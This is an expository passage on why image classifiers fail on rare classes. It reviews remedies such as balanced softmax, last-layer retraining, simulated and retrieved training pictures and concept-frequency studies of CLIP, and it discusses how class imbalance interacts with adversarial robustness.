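Balanced sampling is less risky if it can't affect the features. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*, from July 2026, traces this idea to a 2019 method by Bingyi Kang and co-workers. That method trains the whole network normally, freezes every layer except the last, and retrains the last layer on batches where all classes are equally frequent. The frozen layers can't adapt to the repeated pictures. In the 2026 study, the last layer for CIFAR-100-LT has only 6,400 weights, 64 for each class.

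The 2026 method changes both steps. It trains the whole network with balanced softmax instead of the ordinary loss, and then retrains the last layer with balanced softmax again, on batches of eight pictures from each of 16 randomly chosen classes. On ImageNet-LT, the retraining takes less than a tenth as long as the original training. These are the accuracies there, averaged over three runs:

| Training | Common classes | Medium | Rare | All |
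|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.8% | 47.0% | 22.4% | 46.0% |
| Ordinary, last layer retrained | 65.2% | 50.5% | 32.5% | 49.4% |
| Balanced softmax | 63.6% | 51.4% | 38.2% | 51.0% |
| Balanced softmax, last layer retrained | 54.5% | 48.5% | 45.1% | 49.4% |

The second row is the clearest evidence about the features. Changing only the last layer after ordinary training, with no new pictures, raised accuracy on rare classes by 10 points. The features already contained information about rare classes that the original last layer did not use, as in Van Horn and Perona's isolated test.

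The last row is harder to interpret. The study attributes the extra gain of 6.9 points on rare classes to a last layer that has learned from all classes equally, but the retraining combines balanced batches with a loss that already corrects for the prior. Menon and colleagues' derivation implies that a last layer trained to the optimum this way would favour rare classes by the full imbalance ratio. Actual training may stop well short of that, but the results look like a partial double correction, since common classes lost 9.1 points and overall accuracy fell.

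Results on Places-LT, a long-tailed collection of scene photographs, suggest the same thing. Balanced softmax reached 36.8% accuracy on common classes and 18.6% on rare ones. Retraining the last layer changed these figures to 26.2% and 28.4%. A correction that only removed the rare classes' disadvantage would be unlikely to make accuracy higher on them than on common classes. But overall accuracy rose slightly, from 27.6% to 28.4%, so the first correction was probably too weak. The study did not include retraining the same features on balanced batches with the ordinary loss, which would distinguish between the two explanations.

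Making better use of the features has limits. On CIFAR-100-LT, where a rare class has 20 training pictures or fewer, the full method raised accuracy on rare classes from 9.9% with ordinary training to 25.1%, compared with 57.2% on common classes. Even with a last layer that favours rare classes, the classifier gets about three quarters of their pictures wrong, presumably because the features don't capture much of what distinguishes them.

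Du and colleagues try to make the last layer fairer by calculating each class's weight vector largely from the average features of its pictures, instead of adjusting it step by step. Training on common classes then can't push the vectors of rare classes together, as it did in the experiments of Fang and colleagues. But when a class has only five pictures, the average is still a rough estimate, and it includes any backgrounds and poses those pictures happen to share.

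### Simulated deer for a camera trap

Beery and colleagues wanted to add the missing variety. They used the Caltech Camera Traps, a collection of pictures from the American Southwest, and chose a set of training cameras that had recorded only 44 deer among 13,553 pictures. Other cameras in the collection provided thousands of deer pictures for testing, whereas a truly rare species would have left too few. The team also removed all animals from the ImageNet pictures used to train the network first, so that it would not already have learned what deer look like.

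They then built two virtual forests with software for making video games and placed animated deer in them. One forest had 17 deer models, which the program could show in different poses, from different angles and in different light. For night scenes, the team simulated a camera flash and put small reflective balls on the animals' eyes to imitate eyeshine.

Adding only 120 simulated pictures reduced the error on deer at new locations by 28%, and adding 100,000 reduced it by 39%. In both cases the average error on other animals rose by less than 0.5%. If these reductions are shares of the original error, another set of results implies that the network missed about 78% of these deer at first and still missed nearly half of them after 100,000 simulated pictures were added.

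With 1.4 million simulated deer, the error on real deer fell by 88%, but the average error on the other animals rose by 13%. Deer now made up about 99% of the training pictures, and the next largest class, opossums, had 2,514. The network had come to guess deer by default and called many other animals deer, so the 88% overstates how well it had learned to recognise deer. At 100,000 pictures, the high share of deer is less likely to explain the improvement, because repeating the 44 real deer to the same total gave the same share and made the results worse.

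Simulated deer made the network worse at recognising real ones at the familiar locations. The test pictures there were often almost identical to training pictures because the animals returned to the same spots. A network could do well by memorising the 44 deer, but the simulated pictures made it learn a broader concept of a deer instead. If the team had tested only at familiar cameras, they would have concluded that simulation was harmful.

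To find out which kinds of variety mattered, Beery and colleagues made several sets of 100,000 daytime pictures. One set kept the pose, lighting and deer model fixed, and the others varied one or all of these. Varying all three worked best. Adding night scenes helped more than any of these daytime variations, which makes sense because the cameras had taken about half of the real deer pictures at night. A reserve that simulated horses only in daylight could teach its classifier that an animal photographed at night is probably not a horse.

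New backgrounds also helped. The team cut the 44 real deer out of their pictures and pasted them at random onto photographs of empty scenes. This broke the link between each deer and its background without adding any new deer, and the error fell a good deal. Combining 50,000 of these pictures with 50,000 simulated ones gave the best result. It reduced the error on deer at new locations by 54%, to 36%, and raised the error on other animals there by less than 2%. However, some of the empty scenes came from the test locations, which gave the pasted pictures an advantage over the purely simulated ones.

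When the team plotted the network's features, simulated and real deer formed almost separate groups. The network had apparently learned them as two kinds of deer, yet it recognised more of the real ones, and it isn't clear from the experiment how. Making the simulated deer more like real ones might improve the results further. The method also needs a good three-dimensional model of each species, and at the time, adding one required a graphics artist's help.

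### Generated pictures or pictures from the web?

An image generator is much easier to use than a virtual forest, since a person only has to type "a horse at the edge of a wood at night". But the generator was trained on photographs of horses, and the reserve might do better to use those photographs directly. In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) compared the two options. They generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and retrieved real ones from LAION-2B, the collection of about two billion captioned web pictures that the generator was trained on.

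The program retrieved pictures whose captions contained the name of a class, and pictures that CLIP matched to a description of the class, by either image or caption. It then kept the 30% that fitted the class name best, and the team filtered the generated pictures in the same way. They also removed retrieved pictures that duplicated test pictures. They then trained a CLIP network further on either the retrieved or the generated pictures and tested it on five tasks, including recognizing types of aircraft, models of car and species of flower.

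Training on retrieved real pictures matched or beat training on an equal number of generated ones on every task. The largest difference was on aircraft, where CLIP's accuracy rose from 64.9% to 68.7% after training on 139,000 generated pictures, but to 82.7% after training on 139,000 retrieved ones. On ImageNet, generated pictures sometimes lowered accuracy where retrieved ones raised it. Generating more pictures than could be retrieved didn't make up the difference.

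Geng and colleagues found two causes. Generated pictures had small flaws such as blur, and they often had errors in the details that distinguish one class from another. An aircraft with the wrong number of windows still looks like an aircraft, but it is a bad example of its type. The same problem would affect generated pictures of the two eagles that Nishikawa's classifier confused.

In theory, a generator also can't contain more information about its training images than the images themselves do. It can still combine things in ways that no photograph shows, and Geng and colleagues suggest this as the most promising use. They also cite a study in which generated medical images were better training material than images retrieved from LAION. The generator had been further trained on real medical images, so it contained information that the retrieved images lacked.

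None of the five tasks tested rare classes, and the generator is now old. For the reserve, the comparison favours horse photographs from the web, which are plentiful. But if a web collection has few photographs of an obscure beetle, there is little to retrieve and little for a generator to learn from.

Later methods create artificial examples near the boundary between two classes, where they should help most. The 2026 study of last-layer retraining tested a version that works on features instead of pictures. It moved a training picture's features towards the highest-scoring wrong class until the network scored the two classes about equally, then trained the last layer to score the correct class higher there. On CIFAR-100-LT, this lowered accuracy on rare classes from 25.1% to 20.7%. The strongest competitor of a rare class is usually a common one, so the artificial points lay close to the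 common class's examples and probably pulled the rare class's weights in the wrong direction. When the method picked the competing class at random, accuracy was 26.1%, but this was tested in only one run.

*A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* also lists a 2026 method that generates whole pictures near the boundaries, whose published accuracy on the rare classes of CIFAR-100-LT is 30.1%. It lists balanced softmax without generated pictures at 33.4%. The two figures come from different training set-ups, so they do not show that generating pictures lowered accuracy. They also do not show how generated pictures compare with the same number of real ones.

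The table below compares the measured effects. The loss and last-layer rows, from the 2026 study, show changes in accuracy on ImageNet-LT relative to ordinary training. The deer rows, from Beery and colleagues, show changes in error at new locations. The aircraft rows, from Geng and colleagues, show changes in overall accuracy.

| Method | What it adds | Gain on rare classes | Cost on common classes |
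|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the 44 real deer | No new information | None; more errors on deer | No gain to set against a cost |
| Balanced softmax | Correction for the class prior | 15.8 points | 5.3 points |
| Retraining the last layer after ordinary training | Better use of existing features | 10.1 points | 3.7 points |
| Balanced softmax and retraining the last layer | Both, probably with some double correction | 22.7 points | 14.3 points |
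| 100,000 simulated deer | New poses, light and animals | 39% less error | Under 0.5% more error |
| 1.4 million simulated deer | The same, and a strong bias towards "deer" | 88% less error | 13% more error |
| Real deer on new backgrounds, with simulated deer | New backgrounds, poses and light | 54% less error | Under 2% more error |
| 139,000 generated aircraft pictures | What the generator learned from web pictures | 3.8 points, but the classes were not rare | Not measured separately |
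| 139,000 retrieved aircraft pictures | Real variety from the web | 17.8 points, but the classes were not rare | Not measured separately |

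## Do models trained on web-scale data still fail on rare things?

Instead of collecting more pictures, the reserve could use a model already trained on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web. Those include many horses and llamas, so the reserve's problem would probably shrink. But many things are rare on the web too, and models trained on it still make far more errors on them than on common things.

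### How a model names an animal without labelled examples

CLIP has two networks, one that turns a picture into a list of features and one that turns text into a list of the same length. Training uses web pictures with their captions and doesn't require anyone to supply a list of classes. It adjusts both networks so that a picture's features point in nearly the same direction as those of its own caption and away from those of other captions.

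To use CLIP as a classifier, a person writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a horse". The program then picks the class whose text best matches the picture:

$$\text{answer} = \arg\max_k \frac{f(x)\cdot g(t_k)}{\|f(x)\|\,\|g(t_k)\|}$$

Here $f(x)$ stands for the features of the picture and $g(t_k)$ for the features of the text for class $k$. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between these two feature vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The reserve's staff could add llamas to the list just by typing "a photo of a llama".

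Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the user supplies no labelled examples. The model's pretraining data (the large collection used for its first, general training) almost certainly contained many pictures of llamas with "llama" in the caption, so "zero-shot" does not mean that the model has never seen a llama.

### Counting concepts in the training data

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how much zero-shot performance on a concept depends on pictures of it in the pretraining data. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 existing tests, mostly class names and nouns from captions, and searched for them in five pretraining collections, each with between 3 million and 400 million pairs of pictures and captions.

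They built an index of the captions containing each word, and used a tagging network called RAM++ to check each picture for each concept. They counted a pair only if the concept appeared in both the caption and the picture, because web captions often describe something other than the picture. In 5% to 36% of the pairs, depending on the collection, the caption and the picture had no concept in common.

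Udandarao and colleagues tested ten CLIP models on classification and on matching pictures with captions, and 24 image generators on sets of prompts. In nearly all cases, performance rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the count. For accuracy, this log-linear relation is

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10} n$$

where $n$ is the number of matching pairs and $b$ is the gain from a tenfold increase. Suppose that $b$ is 10 percentage points and that a model gets 30% right on concepts with 1,000 pairs. It would then get 40% right on concepts with 10,000 pairs, 50% with 100,000 and 60% with a million. The first gain of ten points takes 9,000 more pairs and the third takes 900,000. In general, a gain of $\Delta$ points multiplies the number of pairs needed by $10^{\Delta/b}$, so in this example every five points cost about 3.2 times as many pairs, whatever the starting point.

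The line cannot continue forever, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. It also differs in shape from the bird rule, under which each tenfold increase adds fewer points than the last.

More than two thirds of the concepts appeared at almost negligible rates relative to the size of the collections. Largely the same concepts were rare in each collection, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.97, although their makers had gathered and filtered them differently. Switching from one web-trained model to another may therefore not help much when the task is to recognize an obscure animal.

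To test rare concepts directly, the team collected 130,000 pictures of 290 of the rarest, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. They tested 40 CLIP models on this set, called "Let It Wag!", and accuracy was up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet. The gap was smaller for better models. Among the larger models, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet went with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts.

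### Does rarity cause the errors?

The study's full title says that concept frequency "determines" performance, but most of the evidence is a correlation between the two across different concepts. Wormsnakes are rarer in the data than goldfish and also easier to confuse with related species. A model might do worse on wormsnakes even if it had trained on equal numbers of both.

Near copies of test pictures in the training data don't explain the trend, even though common concepts are more likely to have them. Udandarao and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the 50 million pairs most similar to the test pictures from a collection of 200 million. Models trained on the rest were much less accurate overall, but their accuracy still rose with the logarithm of a concept's frequency.

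The trend also appeared in models trained on 30 million artificial pictures and captions, which were designed to have a different mix of concepts. This is some evidence against the explanation that rare things are simply harder to recognise, because different things should be rare in the artificial data. The strength of this evidence depends on how much the two mixes differed.

The graphs also look tidier than the underlying results because each point averages over many concepts of similar frequency. They give little idea of how well a model will do on a single concept, such as one kind of beetle.

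Changing the amount of data and observing the result is better evidence of a cause. Van Horn and Perona did this with birds, and Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, did something similar with web data. They collected 100 billion pairs of pictures and text and drew random samples of 10 billion and 1 billion. Every model trained on 100 billion examples in total, so a model with the 10-billion sample saw each pair ten times. The table gives error rates for their largest model:

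| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| Bird species, after ten labelled examples of each | 41.6% | 39.1% | 36.3% |
| Household objects from around the world, zero-shot | 50.0% | 48.6% | 47.4% |
| Where a household picture was taken, after ten labelled examples of each place | 64.6% | 59.1% | 53.7% |

The last increase made no significant difference on standard tests such as ImageNet, but it did on tests that use pictures from many cultures. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to rare concepts that only the largest collection covers well.

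Random sampling barely changes each concept's share of the data, so rare concepts were as heavily outnumbered in the large collection as in the small ones. The number of training steps was also the same, and only the number of different pictures changed. This suggests that some of the errors occur because rare concepts have few examples in absolute terms. However, the tests group pictures by culture rather than by measured frequency, and ten times the data brought a modest gain of about five points at best.

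### One thing with several names

Counting how often a concept appears in web-scale data is harder than counting a class in a labelled collection. A caption search for "tiger" misses captions that say "Panthera tigris" and includes tiger sharks and the golfer Tiger Woods. Udandarao and colleagues also checked the images, which should remove most photographs of the golfer. But their caption search splits a name such as "night snake" into two words, so a photograph of another snake taken at night can pass the caption check.

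*The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (Parashar, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to handle synonyms and ambiguous words in captions. ChatGPT listed other names for each concept, a string search found every caption containing any of them, and Llama 2 discarded captions in which the word meant something else. The team adjusted the definitions given to Llama 2 until more than 85% of the captions it kept in a small checked sample were relevant. They could not measure how many relevant captions the method missed across the whole collection. The method also misses anything that appears in a picture but not in its caption.

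Random counting errors would usually make the link between frequency and accuracy look weaker than it is, because they put some rare concepts among the common ones and some common concepts among the rare ones. But an ambiguous name can raise a concept's count and also make it harder for the model to learn what the name refers to. Despite these problems, Parashar and colleagues found the same general pattern. CLIP models classified 60% to 80% of ImageNet images correctly overall, but less than 10% of the images in each of more than ten classes, including the night snake.

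A rare name can also cause errors on a common object. In captions from LAION, the web collection, "ATM" appears about ten times as often as "cash machine". When Parashar and colleagues replaced each class name with its most frequent synonym, average accuracy over eight tests rose from 62.6% to 66.0% without further training. On flowers it rose from 68.0% to 76.6%. The model had evidently already learned to recognise some of these things, but did so more reliably when given their more common names.

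### Can more balanced data close the gap?

Parashar and colleagues also tried to balance the data after pretraining. They retrieved 500 pictures per class from LAION, trained a last layer on them, and combined it with the classifier that used frequent synonyms. The table compares the rarest fifth of the classes with the rest, averaged over nine tests:

| Model and method | Other classes | Rarest fifth | Gap |
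|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million pairs, ordinary names | 65.7% | 52.5% | 13.2 points |
| 400 million pairs, most frequent synonyms | 67.8% | 56.9% | 10.9 points |
| 400 million pairs, synonyms and balanced pictures | 72.5% | 56.0% | 16.5 points |
| 2 billion pairs, ordinary names | 68.6% | 58.4% | 10.2 points |

The balanced pictures helped the more common classes most, so the gap between common and rare classes widened, though on ImageNet alone it narrowed slightly, from 9.6 to 8.9 points. Giving every class 500 pictures after pretraining can't undo the effect of pretraining on the features. The pictures retrieved for a rare class may also be worse, since there are fewer to choose from. Five times as much pretraining data narrowed the gap by three points, about as much as better names did.

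The web's contents limit how evenly pretraining data can be balanced. Parashar and colleagues describe how the makers of MetaCLIP, a model similar to CLIP, searched for 500,000 words and phrases and kept at most 20,000 image-text pairs for each. More than half of the searches found fewer than 50 pairs. Some searches also overlapped, such as "sneaker" and "running shoes", so those shoes got a double share.

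Balancing worked better for languages. Wang and colleagues took seven languages, including Telugu and Maori, that each made up between 0.001% and 0.267% of the training examples, and raised each one's share to 1%. Results in those languages improved significantly, with little harm to results in the others. Repeating pictures of real deer had made the camera-trap network of Beery and colleagues worse, but they had only 44 pictures, whereas the rarest of the seven languages had about a million examples (0.001% of 100 billion).

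Developers can also make the imbalance worse. Wang and colleagues found that a common quality filter, which keeps the image-text pairs that CLIP scores as a good match, reduced the cultural variety of the data. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models that answer questions about pictures, describes sampling well-known things more heavily than obscure ones. The stated aim is to cover the obscure ones without letting them overwhelm the training.

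### Rare fish, skin diseases and kidneys

CLIP only matches pictures with texts. Multimodal language models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini, take a picture and a question and write an answer. Their developers seldom publish the training data, so outsiders usually can't count how often a concept appeared in it. Researchers testing these models therefore have to define "rare" in some other way.

In *FishNet++*, Khan, Radwan and colleagues (2025) called a fish species rare if their collection of 17,393 species had only one or two photographs of it. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) judged rarity by how uncommon an anatomical structure is among people. They paired medical images of unusual anatomy with typical ones and asked the same simple questions about both. *Mind the Rarities* (2026) tests the diagnosis of rare skin diseases.

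| Test | Who answered | Common or typical | Rare or atypical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish species | GPT-4o | 17.9% | 1.2% |
| Fish species | Qwen2.5-VL | 6.2% | 0.2% |
| Anatomy | GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% |
| Anatomy | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% |
| Anatomy | Three medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% |
| Skin diseases | MedGemma, small version | 71.8% | 13.0% |

The skin figures can't be compared fairly because the 71.8% comes from a different study with different cases. The fish result is clearer, although a species that people seldom photograph may also be hard to tell from its relatives. GPT-4o named the right genus for 14.1% of the rare fish and the right family for 37.4%, so it often identified roughly what kind of fish it was. Qwen2.5-VL could draw a box around a rare fish about as well as around a common one, so its difficulty was in naming the fish rather than locating it. Even without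 pictures, it matched only 3.6% of common fish names with scientific ones, compared with 40.0% in a collection of birds.

The anatomy errors look more like the default answer of "deer" in the reserve example. The models answered "five" in 74% of cases when shown a hand with more than five fingers, and reported two separate kidneys in 96% of cases when a patient's kidneys had fused into one. These images show atypical members of familiar categories, like the brown dove, and the medical students had little trouble with them. When Mayer and colleagues allowed the answer "Unsure", the leading models chose it for only 2.5% of the atypical images.

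Larger models did not consistently do better on rare cases. Within the Qwen3-VL family, going from 2 billion to 235 billion weights raised accuracy on typical anatomy from 71.0% to 78.0%, but on atypical anatomy only from 25.0% to 25.9%. Telling models that unusual anatomy was possible improved most models' accuracy by 4 to 14 points and made one worse. Letting three leading models reason for longer changed their accuracy on atypical images by at most 4 points. But on rare skin diseases, the larger version of MedGemma got 26.1% right, twice the smaller version's score. Size may help there because naming a rare disease depends on how much a model can store, whereas counting six fingers requires a model to rely on the image rather than on how many fingers hands usually have.

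Specialist training seems to help more, at least in pathology. *DALPHIN* (Lems, Moonemans and colleagues, 2026) compared three models with 31 pathologists on microscope images from 300 cases. PathChat+, a model built for pathology, diagnosed about as well as the experts overall, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse. None of the three reached expert level on rare cancers, though there were few such cases and Lems and colleagues ran no significance tests on them. They suggest the shortfall may be due to scarce and varied training data. GPT-5 and Gemini also scored below trainee pathologists on common cancers, so rarity isn't the only problem.

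*WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer general models on naming things in pictures, from famous landmarks to obscure species and crafts. Answers had to be specific, so "dog" was wrong for a Bichon Frise. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest at 47.4%, followed by Kimi K2.5 at 46.3%. GPT-5.2 scored 28.0%. These scores, from January 2026, understate the models' overall ability because the team removed every question that all five models in a preliminary round got right. The team also sorted questions into easy and hard by how many of those five models failed them, so low scores on the hard questions don't by themselves show that rarity was the cause.

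### Does looking things up help?

A model could look up a fish it doesn't know, but it would first have to find the right description. Khan and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL the ten species descriptions that best matched each picture, according to three CLIP-like models. Accuracy on the species with more pictures rose only from 6.2% to 7.1%, because the models doing the search were also bad at recognising fish. They did find fish of roughly the right kind, so accuracy on the family rose from 30.5% to 46.2%. Further training on labelled fish pictures helped far more, raising species accuracy to 37.0%.

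*Beyond Entity Recognition* (2026) also identifies recognition as a bottleneck. When given the name of the thing in the picture, models became much better at recalling written facts about it, but not at recalling what else it looks like.

Reference works also have a long tail. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) reports on a system that searches Wikipedia to answer questions about pictures. The system answered 74.3% of questions correctly when the subject's page had more than 10,000 views a month, and 41.2% when it had fewer than 100. In about a quarter of the failures the researchers examined, the subject was missing from the reference collection.

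### The same pattern in language models

Language models have a similar problem with facts that no pattern can predict, such as the birthdays of obscure people. According to *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), a model whose probabilities are statistically reliable in a certain sense will invent such facts at a rate close to the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data, even if that data contains no errors. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, about 20% of the birthdays the model produces will be false. The proof uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the share of a sample seen once is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. In Feldman's Zipf example, both were about 17%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the share of questions seen once to set a lower limit on a model's errors. The limit does not apply to every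 kind of falsehood, since the 2023 paper finds no statistical reason for a model to invent facts that its training data repeats. False answers are also not inevitable, because further training can teach a model to say that it doesn't know. Many models still answer, and *PhantomBench* (2026) found that they treat concepts that don't exist much as they treat rare ones.

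## Do the two kinds of error overlap, and does one remedy work for both?

When a training set has few horses and many sparrows, an attacker can alter a picture of either animal just as easily. If scarcity makes a class easier to attack, adding horse pictures could reduce both rare-category errors and adversarial errors. Otherwise, attacks on horses would remain about as successful as before.

### Two ways to be wrong under attack

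A classifier can fail on an attacked picture because it was already wrong about the original or because the attack overturned a right answer. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution*, write this as

$$A_{rob} = A_{nat} - R_{bdy} = A_{nat}\,(1-q)$$

Here $A_{rob}$ is robust accuracy, $A_{nat}$ is natural accuracy (accuracy on unaltered pictures), and $R_{bdy}$ is the share of all pictures that the classifier gets right when they are unaltered but wrong under attack. In the second form, $q = R_{bdy}/A_{nat}$ is the share of right answers that become wrong under attack.

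Suppose a classifier gets 90% of deer and 40% of horses right, and an attack overturns half of the right answers in both classes. Robust accuracy is then 45% for deer and 20% for horses. Horses do worse only because the classifier was less accurate on them before the attack. They would be easier to attack only if the attack overturned a larger share of their right answers.

An ordinary network may be equally vulnerable to attack on common and rare classes. Wu and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10-LT, a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10 with 50 times as many pictures in the largest class as in the smallest. It classified 77.16% of unaltered test pictures correctly, but none after an attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. So $q$ was 100% for every class, and the common classes were no better protected than the rare ones despite having thousands of training pictures. Comparing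 classes therefore requires a network with some robustness to attack.

### How adversarial training works

The usual way to get one is adversarial training, which attacks the network throughout its training and teaches it the right answers for the altered pictures:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner part searches for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the result. Aleksander Madry and co-workers made the standard version in 2017. It takes several small steps in the direction that raises the loss, instead of the single large step of Goodfellow and colleagues, and after each step it brings any pixel changed by more than the limit back within it. This search is called projected gradient descent, or PGD. Most of the experiments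 by Wu and colleagues use five steps, so each update of the weights takes six gradient computations instead of one.

On the same long-tailed data, adversarial training raised accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several strong attacks, from zero to 28.15%. Accuracy on unaltered inputs fell from 77.16% to 62.33%, and the rare classes lost the most. Adversarial training can therefore increase errors on unaltered inputs from rare classes.

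### Are rare classes easier to attack?

*TAET* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives results for individual classes. Its version of CIFAR-10 had a milder imbalance of 10 to 1, so the smallest class, trucks, had 500 pictures if the largest had the usual 5,000. The table shows the results of standard adversarial training for the five smallest classes. The last column and the bottom two rows are calculated from the published figures.

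| Class | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Right answers overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 51.1% | 14.7% | 71% |
| Frog | 62.3% | 17.7% | 72% |
| Horse | 63.9% | 19.3% | 70% |
| Ship | 64.3% | 17.1% | 73% |
| Truck | 54.0% | 10.0% | 81% |
| Average of these five | 59.1% | 15.7% | 73% |
| Average of the five larger classes | 78.9% | 35.6% | 55% |

The smaller classes had lower accuracy before the attack and also lost a larger share of their correct predictions under it. Some classes are easier to attack than others even when the training data is balanced, and Wu and colleagues found that birds, cats and deer are the least robust after training on balanced CIFAR-10. All three are in the larger half of the classes here, so their vulnerability doesn't explain why the smaller classes did worse.

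*Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports a much greater difference, with an imbalance of 50 to 1. For one network, the attack overturned 18% of the right answers in the two largest classes and 71% in the other eight. Part of that gap comes from what the classes depict rather than their size, because the two largest are aeroplanes and cars, while the other eight include birds, cats and deer. Some of those eight are also fairly large, so the group is only loosely "rare".

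The class prior could explain the pattern. Suppose the evidence in a picture favours the right animal by 6 logit points, and training on 100 pictures of deer for every picture of a horse adds 4.6 points to deer. The correct label then leads by 10.6 points for a picture of a deer, but by only 1.4 for an equally clear picture of a horse. An attack that can shift the difference by 3 points would make the classifier mislabel the horse but not the deer.

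Wu and colleagues found that after adversarial training on long-tailed data, the largest classes were more robust than after training on the full balanced collection, even though the balanced collection had at least as many pictures of them. They also found that as the imbalance ratio grew from 10 to 100, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 79.5% to 56.7%, but the overall share of correct answers that AutoAttack overturned stayed between 54% and 57%. The advantage that imbalance gives common classes seems to have protected them about as much as it made rare classes more vulnerable.

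The wrong answers under attack also resemble the ordinary errors on rare classes. Zhao and colleagues found that classifiers often assign altered pictures from rare classes to common ones, especially those with similar features. The reserve's classifier is therefore likely to label an altered picture of a horse as a deer, which is the same mistake it makes without an attack.

### What each remedy does to the other error

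If the class prior makes rare classes easier to attack, correcting for it should help against both kinds of error. Wu and colleagues combined adversarial training with more than a dozen methods for long-tailed data. Balanced softmax, which builds the class prior into the training loss, raised natural accuracy by 12.1 percentage points but robust accuracy by only 2.4. Retraining the last layer on balanced samples raised natural accuracy by 8.6 points and robust accuracy by 0.4. Most of the predictions these methods corrected were evidently still vulnerable to attack.

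Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, started from the other side and changed the attacks used in training. If the network trains on larger changes to horses than to deer, it has to keep the decision boundary further away from the horses. Their limit for a class $y$ is

$$\varepsilon_y = (1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon + \alpha\,\varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{\ln K_y}}{\text{average of } \sqrt{\ln K}}$$

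where $K_y$ is the size of the largest class divided by the size of class $y$, the average is over all training pictures, and $\alpha$ sets how unequal the limits are. The square root comes from a simplified two-class model in which they could calculate what it takes to cancel the imbalance. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a usual limit of 8/255 and CIFAR-10-LT at 50 to 1, the limit works out at 4/255 for the largest class and about 16/255 for the smallest.

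Zhao and colleagues tested both approaches, and a method of their own that combines them, on the same type of network. Their method also attacks the network with altered pictures every ten passes through the data, records which wrong classes the network puts them in, and trains it to separate those classes from the correct ones. "Common" in the table means the two largest classes, whose figures are calculated from the published averages.

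| Adversarial training | Common: natural | Common: attacked | Rare: natural | Rare: attacked | Rare: right answers overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.3% | 79.3% | 47.6% | 13.9% | 71% |
| With balanced softmax | 92.9% | 69.4% | 64.9% | 22.9% | 65% |
| With larger changes to rare classes | 96.4% | 80.7% | 47.6% | 19.5% | 59% |
| Combined method | 90.8% | 63.0% | 68.6% | 28.1% | 59% |

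Balanced softmax helped the rare classes mostly by giving them more right answers to begin with. Larger changes in training did not affect their natural accuracy but made the right answers harder to overturn. Combining the two remedies helped more than either did alone because they work on different parts of the problem. Attacks still overturned more than half of the combined method's right answers on rare classes, and part of the gain came with losses on the common classes. *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) claims better robustness without any loss of natural accuracy, using a penalty on altered pictures that move off the data manifold.

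Small differences between such methods deserve little weight. The percentages Wang and colleagues report are consistent with a test set of only 100 trucks, of which the standard network classified 10 correctly under attack. With so few trucks, its true accuracy on trucks under attack could be from about 5% to 18%.

### Why robustness needs more data

Extra pictures of a rare class usually reduce natural errors on it, but robustness can take far more of them. Ludwig Schmidt and co-workers proved this for a simple kind of data in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). Each example is a list of $d$ numbers, made by adding random noise of size $\sigma$ to each number in its class average, where $\sigma$ grows in proportion to $d^{1/4}$. In a simple case, every number in the first class's average is +1 or −1, and the second class's average has all the signs reversed.

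The noise in each number is much larger than the signal, but a classifier can add up the evidence from all $d$ numbers. One training example is enough to do this well. The classifier uses the example as its weights, and the errors in those weights mostly cancel out when it classifies a new example.

Under attack they don't cancel. An attacker who can change every number by $\varepsilon$ again makes all the small effects add up, so every weight that is too large because of noise gives the attacker more to work with. Averaging $n$ training examples shrinks the noise in each weight to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The attack fails once $\varepsilon\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ is small compared with the signal, which takes roughly

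$$n \ \propto\ \varepsilon^2\sigma^2 \ \propto\ \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

examples. Schmidt and co-workers proved that no other training method can do much better on this data, apart from a factor that grows with the logarithm of $d$.

With $d = 10{,}000$ numbers per example, $\sigma = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a classifier trained on one example gets more than 99.9% of new examples right without an attack, but almost none under attack. It needs about five training examples to get half right under attack, and nine to get about 99% right. With $d = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $\sigma$ increased to match, one training example is still enough for high accuracy without an attack, but getting half right under attack takes about 48, roughly ten times as many as before.

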